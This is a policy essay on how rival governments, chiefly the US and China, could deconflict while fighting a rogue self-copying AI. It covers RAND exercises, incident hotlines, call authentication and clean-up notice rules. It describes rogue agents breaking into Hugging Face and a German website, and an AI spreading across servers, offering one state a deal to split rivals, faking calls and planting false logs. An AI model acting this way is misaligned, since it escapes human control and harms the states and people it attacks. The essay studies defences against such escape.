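The players thought the most effective responses were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan to pre-empt China while asking China to collaborate closely against an AI. Players in every run therefore wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks faster.

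Even without knowing who was responsible, they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They also identified "no-regret" options, which were worth taking whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

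Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in all four runs thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. This supports the idea that a rogue AI would be a common enemy, but the evidence has serious limits. The players were American officials and analysts, and no team played China. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last run. RAND analysts drew the findings from notetakers' records and do not report how many players held each view. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

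The largest gap is that the organisers told the players that an AI was acting alone. A real government would have to work that out for itself, and then its rival would have to reach the same conclusion. Finding a Chinese model on an attacking server would show who had trained it but not who was running it, because anyone can download some Chinese models. Hugging Face's staff used one to investigate a break-in at the company. The players wanted to establish the AI's owner or origin and, separately, whether its attack was an accident.

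Damage to the suspected state would be better evidence. If China's own power stations were failing, American analysts would have reason to doubt that China had planned the attack. A guilty state could stage a few failures at home, but staging weeks of heavy losses would harm it almost as much as a real attack. Each state might therefore come to believe over time that the other was also a victim, provided it could see the other's losses, but governments under attack tend to conceal them.

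### A copy worth keeping

Some of the players wanted to capture versions of the AI and analyse them, since knowing how it worked would help them stop it. But an AI that could seize factories around the world would also be valuable as a weapon, or as a way for a government with lagging AI research to catch up. A rival could not tell whether a captured copy would be studied or used.

A rogue AI may therefore fail one of the four tests of a common enemy, that neither side can use it against the other. A state hoping to capture the AI might leave some copies running so that it could watch them, as B does in the data-centre example, and might delay telling its rival where they are.

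An AI that had escaped one owner could escape the next, so a prudent government would keep its copy on isolated machines or destroy it. But neither government could rely on the other to be prudent, and if B expects A to keep a copy, B has more reason to keep one too. An agreement to destroy every copy would be what Stein calls a dilemma of common interests, in which each side is tempted to cheat. It would need inspectors, and neither state would admit them.

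Rivals can deconflict without agreeing that the AI is the enemy. Two governments with copies locked in their laboratories can both want the AI off public servers, just as two governments with stocks of a virus can both want to end an epidemic. The premise that they would rather stop the AI than exploit it is therefore most plausible for copies at large.

The AI might also try to divide them, for example by offering to leave A's power grid alone if A did not shut down the servers the AI was using on A's territory. The RAND players could not have received such an offer because their AI did not communicate, though they wanted to understand its motives partly to make communication possible. Even if A contacted the AI only to learn what it wanted, B might fear that A was starting to make a deal.

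Such an offer could be tempting even if it were not very reliable. China and Russia stayed out of the American-led defence of Red Sea shipping even after the Houthis, who had promised to spare their ships, hit a Chinese-owned tanker. But the Houthis had leaders who could give orders, whereas copies of an AI may not all keep a bargain that one of them makes. Even agents built on closely related models did not all join the Hugging Face attack. A government would also have to consider what the AI would do once it no longer needed the deal.

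Rivals could hardly make a separate peace with a silent AI like the one in RAND's exercise. An AI that could bargain, and whose copies kept its agreements, could make such a deal, so it would be much harder to unite rivals against it than against the pirates.

### Gaining on the rival meanwhile

The players worried a good deal about opportunism and asked for ways to deter China and other states from aggression while the United States was dealing with the attack. But extra American ships near Taiwan, sent only to discourage China from taking advantage, would look to Beijing much like the mobilisation that players would order if they blamed China for the attack. China might respond with a deployment of its own, which would seem to confirm the Americans' fears.

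The AI would probably not hurt both states equally. A state that relied less on robots and connected factories might let its rival suffer. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists both wanted Japan driven out, but the Communists still gained when the Nationalists lost territory.

Waiting is riskier against an enemy that copies itself. The Houthis were not going to spread to China, so China could leave other countries to deal with them. An AI that doubled its copies every six hours, as in the earlier invented example, would have 16 times as many after a day's delay, unless it ran out of machines first. A state that waited might soon face a much larger outbreak in its own networks. This argument is weaker if the AI spreads slowly or stays out of one country, and a clever AI might do either.

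Rivals can avoid a contest over territory more easily on networks than on land. A state that cleans a server in a neutral country has to control it for a while and could leave spyware behind, so the cleanup could give it an advantage over its rival. But if the hosting company that owns the server cleans it using information from both governments, neither state gains control of it. No third party could do the same for Deir ez-Zor, which had to go to one army or the other.

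Rivals would probably agree that a rogue AI is a common enemy more readily than they did about Islamic State in Syria, but less readily than they did about the pirates, because one side might try to capture the AI or make a separate deal with it. This is a judgement, since nobody has yet faced such an AI. However, even the weaker agreement in Syria was enough for deconfliction, because the rivals' daily calls only required both sides to prefer avoiding an accidental battle.

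### A notice before the blame is settled

The kind of cooperation the RAND players wanted has to wait until a government is fairly sure that its rival is not the attacker, but a government can send a deconfliction notice before then. To tell B "this clean-up is ours and is not aimed at you", A only has to know what its own people are doing, and B can take the message into account while still suspecting that A released the AI. The no-regret steps that Smith and colleagues list don't include a message to Beijing, but a notice of this kind would fit among them.

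Suppose B has been attacked and does not know whether A or a rogue AI was responsible. The table gives invented figures for B's losses, to show when this middle course is worth taking.

| B's choice | If A attacked | If a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against A | 0 | 10 |
| Cooperate fully with A | 12 | 0 |
| Exchange notices and stay on guard | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that A attacked. On average, B loses 10(1 − *p*) if it mobilises, 12*p* if it cooperates, and 2 + *p* if it exchanges notices. Exchanging notices gives the smallest average loss when *p* is between about 18% and 73%. If notices were not an option, B would switch directly from full cooperation to mobilisation at about 45%, where one mistaken intelligence report could change its decision. But if B lost 6 by exchanging notices whoever had attacked, doing so would never be the best choice.

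A might hesitate to send a notice because it would reveal how much A knew. If A announced within hours of the attack that it was about to clean a particular data centre, B might wonder how A had found the copies so quickly. Naming a large block of addresses instead would help a little. Sending routine notices before the crisis would also help, because B could compare the new ones with the normal pattern.

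If A had launched the attack itself, it would send the same notice, since announcing "clean-ups" could lead B's analysts to ignore A's programs. Russian officers did something similar in 2017 when they called before their "dirt strikes" in front of the SDF. If a guilty A is as likely to send a notice as an innocent A, the notice should not change B's estimate of who is to blame.

A's notice states a place, a time and an effect, which B can compare with what happens on its own machines. The notice was never meant to prove innocence, and B need not lower its defences because of it. If A's program turns up in a power station outside the announced block, B has caught A breaking a specific promise, which is better evidence than B would have had if A had said nothing. B can check much less in a neutral country, where it may have no access to the servers.

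The harder case is a guilty state that does exactly what it has announced. A could openly wipe the servers that showed where the AI came from, and B would have agreed to the loss of the evidence. B would do better to accept notices that A will have machines disconnected, but object to wiping them until a neutral company has copied them. Disconnecting a server cuts off the AI on it from the network, keeps most of the evidence, and is easy to undo if A has picked the wrong machine.

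## Whether a line between rivals would work during an AI emergency

State A can send B a clean-up notice only if B has somebody ready to receive it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a direct link between the two governments for warning each other of serious incidents. They have published very little about how it will work.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

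Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at the time that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026). They began in September, and on Sunday the 20th, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that the talks left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing had accepted it by the end of Xi's state visit five days later.

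The two governments announced the result in almost the same words, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council promised the same for "AI incidents". Both also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. China's commerce ministry counted a session at the September trade talks as the first round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

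Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, telling the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still spoke of the channel as something to be set up, so it was probably not yet running almost seven weeks after the announcement. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

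Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. BigGo Finance describes only the leaders' conversation, so it is unclear whether officials also held the November round of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open.

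### What would set off an alert

Three incidents from 2026 show how vague the phrase "serious incident" is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not targeting China. The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship did concern China, but no AI had escaped from anyone's control. In the spring, rogue OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The victim was in a third country outside the channel.

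A rule based on where the AI is acting would be easier to apply than one based on seriousness. For example, it could require A to warn B whenever an AI that nobody can switch off has reached machines outside A's territory, or whenever an AI's mistake has started A's armed forces moving towards B's. The second condition would cover the Chinese ship. The first would probably have covered the agents on the German website, if OpenAI had known about them and been unable to stop them. The threshold cannot be much lower, because most cases of AI slipping out of control do no real harm, and a duty officer who received a warning about every one would soon stop reading closely.

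A government whose own AI has escaped also needs a reason to admit it. Suppose the embarrassment of telling B does A 3 units of harm. If A says nothing, it loses nothing when B never traces the AI, but loses 20 units when B traces it and concludes that A launched an attack. Silence is the better choice only if the chance of being traced and blamed is below 15%. An AI that has spread to B's computers leaves evidence there, so the chance is probably higher. But if A expects B to attack while A's networks are in trouble, the harm from telling B could quickly rise above 3 units.

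### Earlier lines for computer incidents

The United States had tried similar links with both Russia and China. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three channels for computer security. Their governments' technical teams would swap information about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had exchanged arms-control notices since 1988 and were staffed around the clock, would pass on questions about suspicious activity. The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a direct secure phone line. The channels were meant to let each government ask whether the other was behind an intrusion before responding to it.

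The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, when the Obama administration sent Moscow a message through the nuclear centres. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the message described malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems and warned that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day and replied after the election, denying the accusation.

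The equipment worked, since a written message reached the right office and somebody acknowledged it. But a substantive reply took more than a week, and it was a denial. Obama later said he had seen no further tampering with the election process after he confronted Putin in September, but that was before the message was sent, so the message cannot be the reason. WikiLeaks also kept publishing, until the eve of the vote, emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Clinton campaign's chairman. The episode is a poor test of whether the line could clear up an accident, as its designers intended, because Washington was using it to accuse Russia of something deliberate.

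In September 2015 Obama and Xi made a similar agreement on cybercrime. Each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory. If a request got stuck, officials could raise it on a hotline. The governments also promised not to steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. In 2016 the security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but that the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise about trade secrets.

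| Line | American end | Other end | Publicly known emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia, 2013 | State Department's nuclear centre | Defence ministry's nuclear centre | Election warning, October 2016 |
| US–China, 2015 | Justice and homeland security departments | Ministry of Public Security | None |
| US–China, 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | None |

Daily calls about Syria taught American officers which Russian assurances to discount, whereas the 2013 link for computer incidents has carried only one well-known message. An officer who first uses an AI incident line during an emergency will know very little about how the other side behaves.

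### Forged calls

An AI that can imitate voices could phone A's duty officer and pose as B's. It might announce a clean-up that B has not planned, or withdraw a real warning. If it had entered A's networks, it could also read the messages and move off the servers named in them.

The first Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, dealt with part of this problem. It was a teletype link with no voice channel, partly because the two governments feared that leaders might misunderstand each other in conversation. Machines at each end encrypted the text with random characters from tapes that each government delivered through its embassy. Operators used each stretch of tape only once, and they sent test messages every hour to catch faults before anyone needed the line.

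A modern version could use the same principle without much equipment. Diplomats could carry identical printed code books to the two duty rooms every month. When a call came in, A's officer would name a page and line, and the caller would have to read out the six random letters printed there. There are about 309 million combinations, so a guess would almost certainly fail, however convincing the caller's voice. Both officers would then cross out that line. They would also number and time each message, because otherwise an eavesdropper could record a real one and send it again the next day.

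Codes do little good if the AI is inside the computer on which the officer types the message. The duty rooms would therefore need separate devices that never connect to the internet, and keeping them isolated is hard because somebody has to install updates and repair them. Each government might also suspect equipment that the other had supplied, as several navies did when the United States offered them SHADE-t. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research organisation, has proposed CATALINK, an emergency link for leaders of nuclear states, with open designs that every participant could inspect. The proposal addressed nuclear crises, but the same reasoning applies to an AI emergency.

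Officers who know one another have a further check, because a caller who doesn't recall last week's conversation will arouse suspicion. But relying on a familiar contact can delay urgent information. After the Russian officer in the Deir ez-Zor case waited for his usual contact, the investigator advised officers to give such information to whoever answers. Voice cloning makes that advice risky unless the code belongs to the duty room and the officer on shift can use it. Officers should then hear out only callers who give the right code, whether or not they recognize the voice.

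Authentication does not prevent the sender from being mistaken. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a genuine American analyst. If an AI had planted false logs in A's systems, A's officer could send B an authentic warning about an attack that never happened. B's officer would need to know what evidence the warning was based on, for example whether a person had examined an affected machine or only read an automated summary. Two or three standard phrases for the strength of the evidence would convey this without revealing sources.

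### Minutes on the telephone

Phone calls between militaries are slow compared with software. The Russian message took 27 minutes to reach the officer who could stop the strikes near Deir ez-Zor, and ordinary disputes in Syria often needed several calls. The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and infected about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

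A rogue AI's size would limit how fast it could spread in a way that Slammer's did not. The whole worm was 376 bytes long, while a large AI model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Suppose that the model's files total 500 gigabytes, each copy sends out one new copy at a time, and free machines never run out. At one gigabit per second, each transfer takes about 67 minutes, so the number of copies grows by about a third during a 27-minute wait. At ten gigabits per second, each transfer takes under seven minutes, and the number of copies grows to about 16 times its starting value during the same wait.

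However, the AI does not always need to copy itself. Agents that work from their developer's computers, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, can extend their access as fast as they find passwords, though the developer can switch them off.

Officers from A and B could avoid some of the delay by agreeing beforehand on what each side may do without waiting for an answer.

| A's planned step | When A tells B | Whether A waits for a reply |
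|---|---|---|
| Disconnect machines on its own territory | Within an hour afterwards | No |
| Ask a neutral hosting company to disconnect machines | At the same time | No |
| Erase machines in a neutral country | Two hours before | Yes, until the two hours are up |
| Enter machines on B's territory | Before any action | Yes, until B agrees |

The rules are strictest where a mistake is hardest to undo. The two-hour limit prevents B from holding up a clean-up by not answering. But B's duty officer might have nobody to ask at three in the morning, so B would have to give that officer standing authority to object.

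Militaries already work this way. The American and Russian air forces in Syria agreed on radio frequencies and conduct in advance, so American pilots did not have to call the Russian base at Khmeimim before each turn. The analogy is weakest in the last row of the table. In the fast case, the AI could double nine times while A waited an hour for permission to enter B's machines, and A might enter without it. It would be safer for B to act on its own machines using information from A, though A would have to reveal some of what it knows.

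Most of the delay may come before anyone makes a call. The Reuters report about the German website described swarms of agents that had acted unnoticed for months. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to connect their two halves of the same incident. Cutting a call from 27 minutes to five would have made little difference in either case. For incidents like these, a rule requiring developers to promptly tell their own governments about unexplained activity would be more useful.

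### Companies, proxies and third countries

Before the attack near the Conoco plant, Russian officers said that the men gathering by the river were outside their control. Officials would commonly give the same answer in an AI emergency, and it would often be true. Private companies build most of the leading models and own the data centres. Some models are free to download, so an AI on a server in Brazil might come from a Chinese laboratory that has no special control over it.

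According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of warnings about incidents involving each side's own models, but a government can only pass on what its companies report. If the US–China channel had existed in July, American officials could not have told Beijing whose agents had broken into Hugging Face until OpenAI had worked it out.

The choice of office at each end affects how much a call can achieve. In the 2024 AI dialogue, China's side included its internet regulator and its industry ministry as supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials at those agencies can tell a Chinese cloud company to disconnect a customer. The 2026 dialogue began inside the trade talks, with the Treasury secretary leading the American side. Trade officials meet often, and the September session was part of their eighth round, but they do not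 run network defence, so a warning to them would have to pass through at least one more office.

Each government could keep a list of the domestic companies it would call and have those companies keep staff on duty. Otherwise officials would have to find the right people during the emergency, as the Conficker group did. AI developers and cloud companies could also attend a technical session of the US–China dialogue, as shipping companies attend SHADE, though both governments might object to their companies' security staff meeting each other.

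Proxies are a harder problem, because a state may have reasons to pretend that it cannot control them. If B says that the group running a hostile AI is not its own, A cannot find out over the telephone whether that is true. But A can ask whether B objects to A shutting down the group's servers in a neutral country. B then has to choose between protecting the group and leaving A free to act. In the same way, Russia's denial that it controlled the fighters at the Conoco plant left the Americans free to attack them.

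A channel between two governments also leaves out everyone else. The owners of the German website would have learned nothing from a call between Washington and Beijing. Each government would have to pass the warning on, as the Americans promised in 2015 to pass the Syria flight rules to their coalition partners.

### Regular contact before a crisis

American and Chinese analysts broadly agree that the officials concerned should meet long before an emergency. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body called AIRID, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, stay narrow in scope, and give both sides something practical.

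The US-China maritime talks are a mixed precedent. Their agenda was limited to accidents, but that did not protect them from disputes over other matters. Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Russia, by contrast, announced that it was suspending the deconfliction line in Syria but apparently kept answering it.

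China may be more likely to suspend an AI channel if it sees the channel as a sign of good relations. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing treated the 2024 dialogue as a major area of cooperation, much like the climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised way of managing risk. China also suspended the climate talks in August 2022. If that attitude persists, China could suspend the line during a dispute over Taiwan, when a misread cyber incident would be most dangerous. Having duty officers run the line separately from the dialogue would let either government cancel a meeting in anger without cutting the line.

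Changes of government also threaten such a line. In the 2024 Geneva talks, the White House and State Department met with the Chinese foreign ministry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that this channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of who staffed it. More than two years then passed without an official AI dialogue (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but an incident line has to work after they leave. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that the September emphasis on working-level contacts looked like an effort to make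 the stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

The two delegations also have to be able to talk to each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. It recommends starting with narrow technical subjects and discussing red lines only after the two sides have built some confidence. Before the September talks, China reportedly wanted technical rather than political discussion, so the two sides' preferences may now be closer.

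### How much the sceptics would leave

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the first AI talks between the US and China might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but were "unlikely to solve any major problems", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. He also called it "now or never" for the two countries to talk. The two remarks are compatible, because officers on each side would have to agree on what a "frontier model incident" is before they could report one to each other.

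A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a broad framework for cooperation is unrealistic and prefers narrow steps where the risks are clearly shared. In the newsletter aisafetychina, she suggests steps including technical exchanges on testing, agreed terminology, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. She warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Parallel exercises seem especially useful because the players in RAND's exercises were all on the American side. If each government played the same scenario at home and they compared only the calls they would have made, neither would have to show the other its war plans.

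A Chinese official could also reasonably wonder whether an American request for details about a Chinese accident was really an attempt to learn how good the Chinese model was. Bessent told his New York audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Washington had wanted to use the September talks to complain that Chinese companies were training models on the output of American ones, and three days before the Shenzhen summit it tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

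A modest incident line can survive such suspicions if its messages contain little that a spy would want. The place, time and visible effects of an incident are enough for a first warning, so the model's design and test results can stay secret. Brookings and Tsinghua have run an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years, through several periods when the US and Chinese governments were barely talking. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". This is some evidence that regular contact can continue among people who represent nobody officially, but weaker evidence that it can continue among officials, who need permission to attend.

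Distrust also affects how far B should act on a warning. If A tells B that an escaped AI is attacking a certain type of water pump controller, B can check its own pumps and disconnect them for an hour. This is worth doing even though A may be lying, provided that disconnecting them does no great harm. If A asks B to switch off its early-warning radar because the AI has entered it, B should refuse. An agreement could rule out such requests in advance by listing the systems that neither side will ask the other to turn off.

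### Notice without separation

The 2026 channel, as the two governments have described it, would provide advance notice and live contact, two of the five functions of deconfliction. It would not provide separation, so each time clean-up teams got in each other's way, a separate call would be needed, perhaps while the AI was copying itself.

| Function | In the published 2026 agreement | What a fuller arrangement could add |
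|---|---|---|
| Separation | No | Agreed blocks of addresses, and a rule that each side cleans machines on its own territory |
| Recognition | No | Fingerprints of declared clean-up programs, valid only for an announced place and time |
| Notice | Yes, for serious incidents | Notice of the response as well as the incident |
| Live contact | Yes, staffing unknown | Duty rooms with codes and authority to object |
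| Review | Possibly, through the dialogue | A yearly comparison of incidents and near misses |

The third row is the easiest to change. B learns what went wrong from an alert that an AI has escaped, but to avoid a clash it needs to know that A's cyber force will be on a hosting company's servers in Singapore between 2 and 4 a.m. Washington and Beijing could extend the channel to cover notices of such operations without revealing anything about their models.

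Separation would be more demanding, because each side would have to leave some machines alone. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992, including after the fighting in Kashmir in 1999. Rivals could draw up a similar list of networks that clean-up teams must never enter, such as those controlling nuclear weapons or hospitals, without knowing where the AI was. To reveal less, both sides would probably name categories of machine rather than addresses.

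### Lines between states at war

Direct lines can work between states that are fighting each other. The Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations have had a hotline since 1971. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. On 10 May the Pakistani director telephoned his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing. They used the call to end their own fighting, not to coordinate against a common enemy. But the hotline was ready because they had used it in quieter years, often for routine business along the Line of Control that divides Kashmir.

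In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine agreed to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports. Each signed a separate agreement with Turkey and the United Nations, so that neither had to sign with the other. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN officials worked at a centre in Istanbul, where they approved ship movements and sent joint teams to inspect the ships. This lasted a year, until Russia withdrew, and the two armies kept fighting throughout. The arrangement depended on Turkey, which both sides needed and which was willing to host them.

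Neither pair of countries has a publicly known line for AI incidents. The American and Russian militaries opened a deconfliction line in March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but they were not at war with each other, so it is not a wartime example. By the end of that November they had reportedly used it only once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine.

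An Istanbul-style relay would suit an AI emergency in some ways. States at war could each report to a neutral office that already had contacts with hosting companies, and the office could ask a company to disconnect machines without saying which state had found them. But the relay would also delay every message. An extra hour in Istanbul did little harm because cargo ships waited days for an inspection. If an AI could copy itself in seven minutes, the office would need authority to ask for a disconnection as soon as one side reported a server, before consulting the other.
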